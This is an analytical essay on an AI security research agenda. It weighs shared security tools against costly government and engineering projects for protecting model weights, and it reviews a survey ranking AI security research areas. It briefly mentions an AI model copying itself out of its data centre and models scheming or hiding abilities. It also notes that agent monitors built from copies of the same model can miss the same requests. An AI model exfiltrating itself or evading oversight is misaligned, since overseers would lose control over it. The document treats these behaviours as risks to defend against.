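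The chapter on the risk framework is similarly broad. It mainly proposes a prototype document that would adapt existing standards to AI agents and set out who may give an agent more authority and when someone must step in. It also proposes simulated environments for testing agents and systems for monitoring them in use. In both cases, the low cost estimate probably covers only the written protocol or framework. A funder who also wants the testing teams and monitoring systems should ask for a separate estimate.

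## Why shared tools and protocols rank high on cost-effectiveness

At least half of the projects on the published cost-effectiveness list would produce something other organisations could reuse, including the resource hub, red-teaming specifications, incident response playbooks, security standards and a standard taxonomy. All five have low implied costs, unlike nine of the ten most important projects. Economists have a well-known explanation for why cheap work that is useful to many people can still go undone.

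### The public-goods argument

A small team can write a security guide, and each extra copy costs almost nothing. Many companies can use it without getting in each other's way, but each would rather somebody else paid for it, because a company can read the guide whether or not it pays. Economists call this kind of resource a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can easily keep out people who don't pay.

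Suppose a guide to handling attacks on AI systems costs $300,000 to write, and 100 companies would each avoid $20,000 in losses by using it. The total gain is $2 million, but no company will spend $300,000 to save $20,000. If each company paid $3,000, each would gain $17,000. But a company that refused to pay would gain the full $20,000, as long as the others still funded the guide. If enough companies refuse for this reason, nobody writes the guide.

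A foundation that pays the $300,000 itself gets $6.67 of benefit per dollar. If it instead bought one company a $10,000 security product that saves the company $20,000, the calculated benefit would be $2 per dollar. But the foundation's money would probably add nothing, because the company already had good reason to buy the product itself.

If the argument is right, a public good should do well on the agenda's formula in three ways. Its effort score should be low because a small team can produce it, few existing efforts should count against it because nobody wants to pay for it, and its importance score should be high because the benefits to many users add up. The low implied costs are consistent with the first two predictions, but the importance scores don't fit the third well, since the hub's is the lowest of the 20 published projects. Apart from standards, these five projects rank high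 because they appear to cost little, not because the experts thought their reach made them vital.

Gekker and colleagues worry about free-riding mainly in information-sharing networks, where they suggest charging membership fees and making access depend on contributions. These remedies work for a network because it can exclude people, but a hub that excluded people would no longer be open.

Plenty of people publish security guides for free, even though the argument also implies that too few would be written. Companies do it to attract customers, researchers to build a reputation, and government agencies because it is their job. They have less reason to reconcile their guide with everyone else's or to keep it up to date five years later, so a funder may add more by paying for that work than for another first draft.

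### What the five projects would produce

The hub is for people who have to secure AI systems and can't tell which resources to trust. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. Each entry in the hub would list a tool's uses, its limits and the date of its last review. A short "Start here" section would help software developers who aren't security experts. For the hub to succeed, its curators would have to be selective, make entries easy to find and mark outdated ones.

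Some of this already exists. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) includes a tool that recommends protections based on the user's answers. MITRE, an American nonprofit, also keeps adding to its ATLAS threat database. According to Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?*, one addition in 2026 covers attackers who steal the credentials for tools that an AI agent can use. Neither resource is a curated collection of other people's work, so a hub could still be useful, but a security team that already uses both would gain less from it than a team that uses neither.

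Red-teaming specifications would fill a gap in the market for security tests. Companies can already hire testers to imitate determined criminals and some of the more capable hacking organisations, though often at a high price. But Gekker and colleagues say no commercial service can fully simulate a well-funded state. A company can also weaken a test by giving the testers too little time, forbidding their best methods or ignoring what they find.

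The specifications would set how many person-years of expert work a test needs and what the testers may do. To imitate a state attacker, testers might start with an employee's credentials, entry to the building and detailed knowledge of the systems. The company would then have to fix the flaws they found within a set time, for example two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, and let them retest. If the rules are too strict, companies will reject them, and if they are too vague, a company can underspend and still claim to comply. No general standard of this kind existed when the agenda came out.

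Playbooks let companies make decisions in advance that their staff would otherwise argue about during an attack. Companies have established ways to handle a data leak, but mostly lack them for a stolen or corrupted model. If someone tampers with a model that hospitals use, its developer may have to cut off access or return to an earlier version, while each hospital decides whether to switch off an application that its staff rely on. A playbook has to specify who can order each step and how the developer and hospitals will coordinate. Gekker and colleagues also propose practice exercises, and tools for detecting tampering and restoring a safe version.

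Newcomers to this area are advised to review the many existing efforts before starting another. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025) takes that approach, recommending that AI companies help update the existing playbooks of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and that government, companies and nonprofits regularly practise responding together. Revising playbooks that responders already use may well do more good than writing better ones they have never seen.

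Security standards would give organisations a common baseline, so each hospital or bank wouldn't have to work out for itself what makes an AI system secure. Gekker and colleagues suggest starting with a grid that matches protections to the parts of an AI system. For instance, everyone might have to isolate software components from each other, while duplicate hardware might make sense only for critical infrastructure. Other standards would cover attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and ways to protect weights during training without noticeably slowing the training. Anyone writing a standard would need measurable requirements, advice from the people who will apply it, and information about attacks that victims never made public.

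Several organisations have published parts of this. Zeltser writes in *Making Sense of Security for AI* that each existing framework covers one part of the work. One from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, names components to protect. The "Top 10" from OWASP, a group that publishes software security guidance, ranks risks to applications, and the international standard ISO 42001 specifies management controls. NIST released its framework as a preliminary draft in December 2025. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, it adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI and gives each item a priority from 1 to 3.

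Zeltser and Sounil Yu responded to this patchwork with their own framework, a grid of eight kinds of AI asset and six kinds of defensive activity. It may well be useful, and they have mapped it to other frameworks, but it also gives security managers one more framework to consider, which is a risk with any attempt to unify the field.

The taxonomy project deals with words that different groups use differently. "Alignment", for example, can mean that an AI system follows its user's wishes or that it respects the values of society. Gekker and colleagues propose a public glossary, workshops, surveys of how people use the terms, and tests of whether new definitions help. They warn against standardising too early, because some disputes about words are really disputes about ideas, which a common definition would hide.

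NIST released a draft with a similar aim, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), on November 9, 2026. It sorts attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, and adds a glossary meant to establish a common language. NIST (2026) says that the draft focuses on AI agents and should inform later standards, and is taking comments until December 18. The draft uses "SI" (for "super intelligence") where the agenda and most of the other frameworks use "AI", so readers must learn a new term, which works against the goal of a common language.

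The draft doesn't fill the whole gap either, because it classifies attacks, while the agenda's project is mainly about how security relates to ideas such as alignment and control. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, sorting the weaknesses in AI systems into 31 classes. All three could be useful, but somebody has to work out how attacks in one list correspond to weaknesses in another. For threat catalogues, Gekker and colleagues similarly favour extending and connecting existing schemes over inventing parallel ones.

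### How cheap the work really is

The experts who estimated effort scored short descriptions of tasks, such as developing recommendations for incident response. Each project needs further work before it protects anyone, and most of that work falls to people other than its authors. Without the effort rubric, outsiders can't tell how much of this work the experts included in their estimates.

The last column of the table shows how many times higher than estimated each project's true cost would have to be for its cost-effectiveness to fall to 0.18, the deterrence strategy's score and the highest among the nine expensive projects. The figures are calculated from the published scores, with the deterrence strategy's own cost left unchanged.

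| Project | Task the experts scored | Further work it needs | Cost increase that would erase its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource hub | Set up a collection | Review entries and remove old ones | 13 times |
| Red-teaming specifications | Write the specifications | Run the tests, fix the flaws and test again | 7 times |
| Incident response playbooks | Develop recommendations | Hold exercises and give staff authority to act | 6 times |
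| Security standards | Formulate technical standards | Change systems, check compliance and revise | 3 times |
| Standard taxonomy | Improve the terms | Persuade people to use them and keep them current | 3 times |

The claim that the work is cheap is fairly safe for the hub, since only a very bad estimate would be off by a factor of 13. It is less safe for standards and the taxonomy, because project costs are easy to underestimate by a factor of three, especially when several organisations must agree on a text.

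Red-teaming specifications are hard to rank by cost-effectiveness. Writing them may take a few experts some months, but each serious test then takes person-years of scarce skill. If the ranking includes the cost of testing, the project could easily lose its lead. If it leaves that cost out, it shouldn't credit the project with the full benefit of the tests either, because a specification reveals no flaws unless someone has the resources to follow it.

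Adoption costs can also cancel most of the gain from a public good. If each of the 100 companies in the earlier example has to spend $15,000 of staff time to adopt the guide, each company's gain falls from $20,000 to $5,000. The total gain is then $500,000, which still exceeds the $300,000 the foundation spent on the guide. If only 20 companies adopt it, the total gain is $100,000, which is $200,000 less than the foundation spent.

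A survey of over 300 security professionals suggests that it could be hard to get people to use AI-specific guidance. Zeltser reports that they mostly protect AI with their existing general security tools and processes, and least often with products made for AI. Fewer than half said that their chief information security officer or central security leadership was mainly accountable for AI security decisions. One in eight said that several leaders shared accountability with no main owner, and another one in eight said that their organisation hadn't settled who was accountable. In such organisations, even a good playbook may go unread because nobody is responsible for following it.

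Respondents probably care about the subject more than most people, so the actual situation may be worse. But the results also suggest that, if security teams prefer tools they already know, adding AI guidance to those tools and to existing procedures would be an easier route to adoption than asking people to learn a new system.

### The CVE catalogue and the cost of upkeep

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme is probably the best guide to what happens when a shared security resource succeeds. Since 1999, it has given each publicly disclosed software flaw an identifier, so that two companies discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. MITRE runs it with US government funding, and people worldwide use it.

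The CVE programme nearly lost its government funding in April 2025. According to Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding*, the government announced an 11-month extension on the day the funding was due to end. ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reports that CISA later said it would keep funding the programme after the 11 months, but that even the programme's board couldn't see what the new contract contained. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a more permanent solution, proposed by June 2026, that would write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill.

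The programme was so vulnerable to a funding cut because it was a public good. Its users had no need to pay while one government did, so they realised how much they depended on that government only when the funding was about to stop.

Upkeep also takes much more work than it used to. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, partly because AI models now help find flaws. The CVE programme published more than 67,000 entries in 2026 up to September 18, or over 250 a day. At ten minutes each, these would take more than 40 hours of work every day.

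In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE entries. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA hadn't released the baseline figures needed to measure improvement. NIST has a similar problem with its National Vulnerability Database. *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST asked the public in August how to modernise the database.

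MITRE has tried to spread responsibility more widely for ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' methods. ExecutiveBiz's *MITRE Launches ATT&CK Advisory Council* (2026) lists twelve council members, including people from Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and CISA, who will advise on keeping the catalogue going. An advisory council brings in expertise and makes users feel some responsibility, but it doesn't fund staff.

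A catalogue of AI flaws could need even more upkeep than CVE. With ordinary software, a developer can often fix a flaw and tell users which version is safe. Alhajjar and colleagues found that many AI vulnerabilities can be only partly fixed and can persist across model versions, so an entry might stay open for years while its advice changes. They also say the field lacks clear criteria for classifying these weaknesses and adding them to existing catalogues. NIST (2026) also argues, based on a mathematical proof, for continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems.

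Upkeep could easily take more work than building the first version. Suppose the hub takes one person-year to build and half a person-year to maintain in each of the next four years, for a total of three person-years. If the effort raters counted only the initial build, including upkeep would lower the hub's cost-effectiveness score from 2.29 to 0.76. It would then rank fifth if the other scores stayed the same, but some of them would also fall because hardware and playbooks need maintenance too. Still, upkeep probably adds proportionally more to the total effort for projects that take very little work to start.

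The number of attacks such resources prevent is harder to estimate. CVE is clearly useful, because scanners and other security products read its entries automatically. But better entries don't shorten anyone's list of flaws waiting for a fix, as the consultant Cian Heasley points out in IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026). Neither the accounts of CVE nor the agenda's chapters on these five projects compare breaches at organisations that follow a shared guide or standard with breaches at similar ones that don't. Researchers could start with a smaller study, such as giving a playbook to half of a group of companies and timing how quickly each half contains a simulated attack.

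### Whether a guide matters against a state attacker

Shared documents can describe the defences a company needs to protect its model weights from an intelligence service, but they can't supply them. Gekker and colleagues think that full protection against such an attacker needs isolated facilities and help from counterintelligence agencies, and would take at least five years.

The importance ratings seem to support this objection. The hub was meant to cover defence against nation-states, yet only one rater gave it a 5. The published scores for playbooks imply that eight of twelve raters chose a 3. Standards did much better, and four of fourteen raters gave them a 5, so the experts evidently didn't dismiss every project whose output is a document.

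Guides may be useful despite their low ratings. Most organisations have more to fear from criminals than from a determined intelligence service, so a guide that helps thousands of them avoid basic mistakes could prevent a lot of harm even if it didn't protect any model weights from a state.

Supporters can also reply that later work depends on shared protocols. If one company records an attack as "prompt injection" and another records the same attack as "data theft", an analyst who combines their reports will miss the connection. Gekker and colleagues call a common way of classifying AI security incidents "a prerequisite for nearly all other efforts" in information sharing. The history of CVE supports this claim, since an industry of security products now relies on its identifiers.

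But CVE is a famous success, and we rarely hear about the glossaries and databases that people built and then ignored. CVE also stopped being a small project long ago, so a funder who combines its usefulness with the cost of a repository run by two volunteers would overestimate the cost-effectiveness of shared tools.

Some of the work in the agenda is going ahead without a common protocol. AI companies and cloud providers are already building confidential computing systems, although the field has no standard for attestation, which is how a secure chip proves to an outsider what code it is running. Gekker and colleagues expect a standard to save engineers a lot of effort. They also say that the hub can operate without a formal taxonomy.

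Raising a protocol's score to reflect the work it would make possible could also count that benefit twice. The raters judged how significant each project was for advancing AI security, and some may already have given a protocol credit for that work. We can't tell whether they did from a single rating per project, though the organisers could have asked raters to score the direct and indirect benefits separately.

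The dependence argument is therefore most convincing where people have to combine or compare information. Companies can't pool incident reports without compatible categories, and auditors can't compare two companies without common requirements. This is a good reason to value incident classification and security standards more highly. The argument is much weaker for the hub or a general glossary. The case for those depends on whether they are cheap, stay current and find enough readers.

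## Why government programmes and deep engineering rank high on importance

Many of the projects the experts rated most important involve work that no guide can replace, such as redesigning chips or threatening a foreign government with sanctions. Gekker and colleagues don't report the experts' reasons, but several of these projects make sense only if the attacker is a foreign intelligence service that badly wants the weights.

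### The attacker at Level 5

In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for protecting model weights. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) says that many leading AI companies now use this work as a standard. Each level is based on the most capable attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop only the least capable attackers, and the table describes the other levels. The times in the table are Gekker and colleagues' estimates for AI companies.

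| Level | Attackers it should stop | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | No estimate |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | About 1 year |
| 4 | Highly sophisticated hacking organisations | 2–3 years |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority | At least 5 years, with government help |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the Level 5 attacker in more detail. This draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of engineers and security specialists, assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They could spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, using access that their government has developed over decades.

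Such an attacker has many alternatives to hacking. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the 2024 report, counts 38 ways to attack. Nevo's 2025 essay for the think tank IFP, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, lists methods such as bribing an employee, planting a job candidate, picking up signals that equipment gives off, and breaking in with weapons.

A company can't run its own counterintelligence service or classified site, and it has too little reason to pay for this level of security. Suppose a theft would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, and $20 billion of security would lower the chance of theft from 60% to 10%. That security would save the company an expected $5 billion, which is less than it costs, but it would save the company and everyone else combined an expected $50 billion.

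Some attacks might not hurt the company at all. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden flaw to use in a war, which wouldn't affect the company's profits in peacetime. Brundage, in *Why Security Comes First*, adds that a company with lax security may never find out about a theft. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that slows down to protect itself can fall behind rivals that don't.

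Company policies seem to fit this explanation. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only Level 2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Anthropic (2026) published a new version of its safety policy in February, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

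### Proposals for reaching Level 5

Nevo proposes a US government programme that would coordinate work on software, hardware, staff, facilities and security operations over the next two to three years. The facilities would be built in stages, after a study of whether a Level 5 data centre is feasible. The Defense or Energy Department would first pay for small pilot sites that run finished models but don't do the main training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them with companies, much as it runs the national laboratories. Several times a year, the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with methods that commercial testers can't use.

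The tens of billions cover only the full-scale sites. Nevo gives no budget for the chip research, software or staff vetting, so the whole programme would cost more.

Nevo wants the country to have the option of Level 5 in two to three years, without necessarily using it everywhere, so this timeline doesn't contradict the agenda's minimum of five. The task force has a similar aim. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described it as a group of around 40 people who wanted AI companies to be able to deploy Level 5 within three years. By March 2026 it had a technical group of 100, and its draft aimed for 2028 or 2029. A company that had prepared could then switch to Level 5 within six months of deciding to.

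Six months could be too long, though. If a company waits to start until a model proves strategically important, an attacker has six months to steal it before the protection is in place.

These dates are also targets, and the documents that give them share contributors. Sella Nevo is a senior author of the 2026 agenda, and Thiergart and colleagues thank three other agenda authors for contributing to the draft standard. The documents' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

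The draft standard would keep the weights in a sealed part of a network with no outside connections. Only code that had passed tests and carried an approved digital signature could run there, and the hardware would limit how fast data could leave. This limit works because the weight files are huge. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes them as terabyte-scale, too large to memorise and hard to smuggle out unnoticed. At 100 kilobytes per second, copying one terabyte would take almost 116 days.

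The same limit does little to protect research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A state that fails to steal a model might still learn enough to build a similar one.

Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, that anyone can reliably detect data a sophisticated attacker has tampered with, or that long-distance links between sites can be secure. If the links aren't secure, large data transfers would have to use encrypted physical media, which might rule out training one model across distant sites.

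### What the government projects would change

A deterrence strategy tries to change the attacker's decision. In a simple model, a state attacks if:

chance of success × value of the theft > chance of punishment × cost of the punishment

Deterrence and engineering make each other more effective. Suppose stolen weights would be worth $10 billion to a state that has a 30% chance of getting them, so its expected gain is $3 billion. If sanctions would cost it $5 billion, they will deter it only if it thinks they are more than 60% likely. If it thinks they are only 20% likely, they won't deter it. But if better security cut the chance of success to 5%, the expected gain would fall to $500 million, and sanctions it thinks 20% likely would be enough to deter it.

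Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed, largely classified policy to guide officials and a shorter, vaguer public statement to warn other states. Officials would also need to know which laws allow each response. They would have to choose the wording carefully, because naming AI systems as strategic assets could draw attention to the systems' value and weaknesses.

The threat would also work only if the government could identify the culprit. According to Gekker and colleagues, the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public. Sanctions can't deter a thief who expects nobody to notice the theft, so the strategy depends on companies detecting thefts.

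The US already had part of such a policy. A 2024 presidential memorandum made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign spies, but as of July 2026 the government hadn't said what would happen to a state that stole it. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), no federal agency is responsible for leading a national response to attacks on data centres, because the government hasn't designated the industry as critical infrastructure.

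Intelligence sharing makes it harder for attackers to reuse their methods. North Korean operatives, for instance, have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies. If an agency learns that they are now applying to AI companies, it can tell those companies what to look for without revealing its source. The operatives then need a new method instead of using the old one on each company in turn.

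The agencies would have to do most of this work. Nevo wants a dedicated programme that collects intelligence on threats to AI systems, sends out regular and emergency reports, and speeds up security clearances for key company staff. Some channels already exist, including CISA's cyber defence partnership with companies. Gekker and colleagues suggest building on these and giving the NSA's AI Security Center a larger role. Speed matters because a weakness in an AI system may be out of date within months.

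Public-private partnerships would pay for protection that a company can't justify buying, or give it access to protection that it can't buy. The Energy Department is an obvious partner because it already guards nuclear material at its sites, though its early AI partnerships have focused on scientific research. A government could share the cost of a secure site or promise to buy services from companies that reach a certain level of security. Such contracts often run for more than twenty years, so they have to last through several changes of government.

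By late 2026, the government had made more visible progress on standards than on facilities. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that NIST released a draft analysis of threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security. A NIST (2026) workshop programme lists talks on the draft Level 5 standard and a RAND standard for Level 3. RAND has given the government and leading AI companies recommendations for building highly secure data centres.

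### How the engineering projects work

**Confidential computing** protects a model's weights while the model runs. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip produces a signed record of the code it is running. A separate system checks the record and releases the decryption key only if the code is approved. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read.

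Cloud companies already sell versions of this, but these products don't meet Level 5. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of the protection, and that commercial products aren't designed to resist physical attacks. Another unsolved problem is that an attacker might combine several approved operations to leak data. Chip makers need years to add security features, so AI companies have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

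**A tamper-resistant module** would go further by sealing the weights and the processor in one device. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, such as one to run the model on a prompt. Banks and other organisations already use sealed devices to protect encryption keys, but those do simple calculations, while this one would need the equivalent of a full AI chip. Gekker and colleagues want it to run less than 10% slower than an unprotected system.

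They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against state attackers, and think the complete module is probably several years away. Even a perfect module would have to give answers, and an attacker who collects enough of them can train an imitation of the model. Shorter or less precise answers would make this harder, but could also make the model less useful.

**Formal verification** uses mathematical proof to show that a system always has a certain property, such as never sending out more than a set amount of data. A proof can cover every possible input at once, which testing usually can't do. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need 585 years to try them all.

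Few engineers can write such proofs, and the work has always been slow. Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding tools to make it much cheaper. But a proof covers only what the engineers specified, so a proven limit on network traffic doesn't stop an employee from carrying a disk out of the building.

Permission frameworks control what AI agents can do. An agent would get a temporary identity with access only to what its current task requires, and would need a person's approval for anything costly or risky. The limiting factor is people's attention. If a company's agents make 1,000 requests a day and each takes a minute to check, checking them all takes almost 17 hours, and tired reviewers start to approve everything.

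Having agents check each other is less safe than it sounds. If two people each miss 10% of bad requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of bad requests get past both. But two copies of the same model may miss exactly the same requests, in which case the second check adds nothing. One alternative is to let an agent act provisionally and undo the action if a reviewer objects, but this works only for reversible actions.

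**Secure code generation** would make AI systems better at writing safe software. A model writes a program, automated tools look for flaws, and the model uses the results to fix the program or is trained on them. This matters well beyond AI companies, since AI was writing about half of Google's new code by early 2026. In RAND's July interview, Nevo expected AI to help cyberattackers more than defenders in the near term, which would make flaws in ordinary software more dangerous.

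Models write better code when they have more computing time, but Gekker and colleagues say nobody has established how far this applies to security. They also warn that large companies may overtake specialised tools, so an outside team might do more lasting good by building a public test of how secure model-written code is.

Neither Gekker and colleagues nor Nevo gives a budget for any of these five projects. Their time estimates consist of dates for the module and general remarks about the rest.

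The Level 5 attacker can't fully explain the importance ranking, because permission frameworks and secure code generation have less to do with foreign spies than the other projects do. These two probably rank high because so many organisations will use AI agents and AI-written code. Some defences against states also protect against AI systems themselves. Thiergart and colleagues say such measures would substantially help against one that tries to copy itself out of the building.

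### Why half a defence may be worth little

The first few defences look almost useless when an attacker can choose among many routes. Suppose there are ten ways to steal the weights, each with an independent 20% chance of success, and the attacker tries them all. The table shows the chance that at least one works.

| Routes closed | Chance that the theft succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 1 | 87% |
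| 5 | 67% |
| 9 | 20% |
| 10 | 0% |

Closing the first route lowers the attacker's chance of success by less than 3 percentage points, while closing the last lowers it by 20. Closing half of the routes brings only about a quarter of the benefit. Real routes aren't equally easy or fully independent, and nobody can close them all, but a patient state with a large budget is fairly close to the attacker in this example.

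Some projects also provide no benefit until they pass a threshold. A half-finished module protects nothing, and a threat of sanctions won't deter a state that doesn't believe it. The benefit may therefore come late or never, and a late defence can't recover weights that have already been stolen. Suppose a defence would prevent $1 billion of harm a year. Over the next ten years, it would be worth $10 billion if it were ready today, but $5 billion if it took five years to build. If it also had a 40% chance of failing, its expected value would be $3 billion. The experts rated how much each project mattered, apart from its difficulty, so their ratings may be closer to the $10 billion than to the $3 billion.

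The thresholds are less sharp against weaker attackers. A criminal group may know only two of the ten routes, so closing those two stops it. Nevo argues that each part of his programme would be worth doing on its own. Deterrence can also work partially, because states differ in how much they want the weights and how much they fear sanctions. Gekker and colleagues think that even partial success would make a real difference. A warning about fake job applicants is useful even if nobody builds a secure data centre.

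### Costly by nature or costly as described

Most of these projects include some work that a small team could start soon. The smaller pieces in the table are mostly the agenda's suggestions.

| Project | A smaller piece of it | What makes the whole expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence strategy | A study of suitable responses to each kind of attack | Agreement between departments, and carrying out the threat |
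| Intelligence sharing | Unclassified warnings about current methods | Clearances, and the risk of exposing sources |
| Public-private partnerships | A joint security test | Secure sites and contracts lasting decades |
| Confidential computing | A common format for the chip's signed record | New chip features |
| Tamper-resistant module | Research on how much a model's answers reveal | Designing and making the device |
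| Formal verification | A proof for one limit on outgoing data | Proofs for many connected systems |
| Permission frameworks | A survey of how companies control agents now | Rules that work across companies without exhausting reviewers |
| Secure code generation | A public test of code security | Rewriting old software in critical systems |

The module is inherently expensive, because the smaller piece only answers a research question and somebody still has to make the hardware. Permission frameworks look expensive mainly because their description is so broad. Their implied cost of about 1,500 is even higher than the module's, probably because the raters had a general solution in mind, but a company could limit its own agents without waiting for one.

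The cost of the deterrence strategy, by contrast, may be underestimated. Its implied cost of 260 is about an eighth of confidential computing's, which is plausible for writing a policy and getting it approved. Enforcing the policy could do much more harm. After the first serious theft, the president might have to impose sanctions that also hurt American companies, or reveal how the government knows who was responsible. If the president does neither, other states have less reason to believe the next threat. A fairer estimate would include some of this harm, weighted by the chance that deterrence fails.

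### Should security come first?

Shortly before the Trump administration took office in 2025, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that nobody can govern a technology that anyone skilled enough can steal. A company might study a model carefully and decide to limit its use, but that decision has little effect if a foreign government has a copy.

His other main argument is that slow work has to start early, even if other work matters just as much. AI systems may be able to help with research on making later systems safe, but secure chips, data centres and security clearances will still take longer than the gap between one generation of models and the next.

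The argument about time is convincing for facilities, hardware and vetting. It is weaker for secure code and formal verification, because AI may speed up that software work too. It also doesn't show that the slow work will succeed. If a working AI company cannot reach Level 5, a determined state will get the weights anyway, and the money might have done more good securing many organisations against criminals.

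Tight security also slows research. Under the draft standard, a researcher couldn't run new code next to the weights until it had been tested and signed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that investigating a suspected attack is expensive too, because stopping a training run wastes computing time. Brundage accepts that there would be delays but thinks better security would help the US keep its lead overall. He wants companies to act together so that none of them loses by going first. Nevo's plan to prepare the tools without using them yet would postpone most of the delay until a company switched to Level 5.

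Secrecy also has drawbacks. If the design of a secure site is classified, outside researchers can't check it for mistakes, and voters can't judge whether it was worth tens of billions of dollars. Government vetting can cover a person's finances, foreign contacts and mental health treatment. Some good researchers would refuse to undergo it, and others would fail for reasons unrelated to spying.

The most serious objection may be that Level 5 concentrates power. The draft standard is mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research, when their best models may be worth more used internally than sold. A few companies and agencies would then control the most capable systems, in buildings that almost nobody else could enter. Gekker and colleagues suggest independent audits, perhaps through a joint board of government and industry, so that neither side dominates the partnership. That wouldn't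 help much if both sides wanted to hide the same thing, so the board would also need members with security clearances who answer to neither. Weak security wouldn't spread power fairly either, because the models would go to whoever was best at stealing them.

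## What other expert rankings found and how well such judgements hold up

The closest parallel to the 2026 agenda is a survey that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published in May 2025. O'Brien and colleagues listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025, a response rate of 10.3%.

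Respondents chose the categories they knew best and rated their agreement with two statements about the areas in them, from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving an area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives a "promise" score of up to 25.

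| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing models for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
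| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing models' hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given a 4 instead of a 5, the area would have ranked third. The sixth area, detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, had 16 raters, so its score is much more reliable.

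O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings for either question. One of these was auditing, so the survey has no result for the project that does best on the agenda's two measures combined. Only four people rated the importance of each area in the cybersecurity category, and only seven rated each one in hardware and infrastructure, so the results for these 13 areas probably come from at most eleven people.

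### What $10 million over two years leaves out

According to O'Brien and colleagues, eight areas were highly important but not tractable with this much money and time.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| How language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 |
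| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 |

"Not tractable" is too strong for most of them, since only two of the eight averaged below 3, which meant "neutral". The area on how models reason ranks twelfth for promise, so it appears on the survey's lists of both promising and difficult areas.

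The budget and deadline explain much of this result. At $250,000 per person per year, $10 million pays for 20 people for two years. That could be enough to build a good set of tests for dangerous abilities, but not to design a secure chip and get it into data centres.

Judging work by what a fixed budget could achieve can also undervalue larger projects that avert more harm per dollar. Suppose a set of tests costs $10 million and averts 10 units of harm, while a secure chip costs $200 million, takes five years and averts 400 units. The chip averts twice as much harm per dollar, but $10 million and two years might produce only a design. A respondent who answered the question correctly would therefore rate the chip as less tractable. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put such work at a disadvantage, and recommend separate programmes for supply-chain security and confidential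 computing, lasting two to five years with budgets of more than $10 million.

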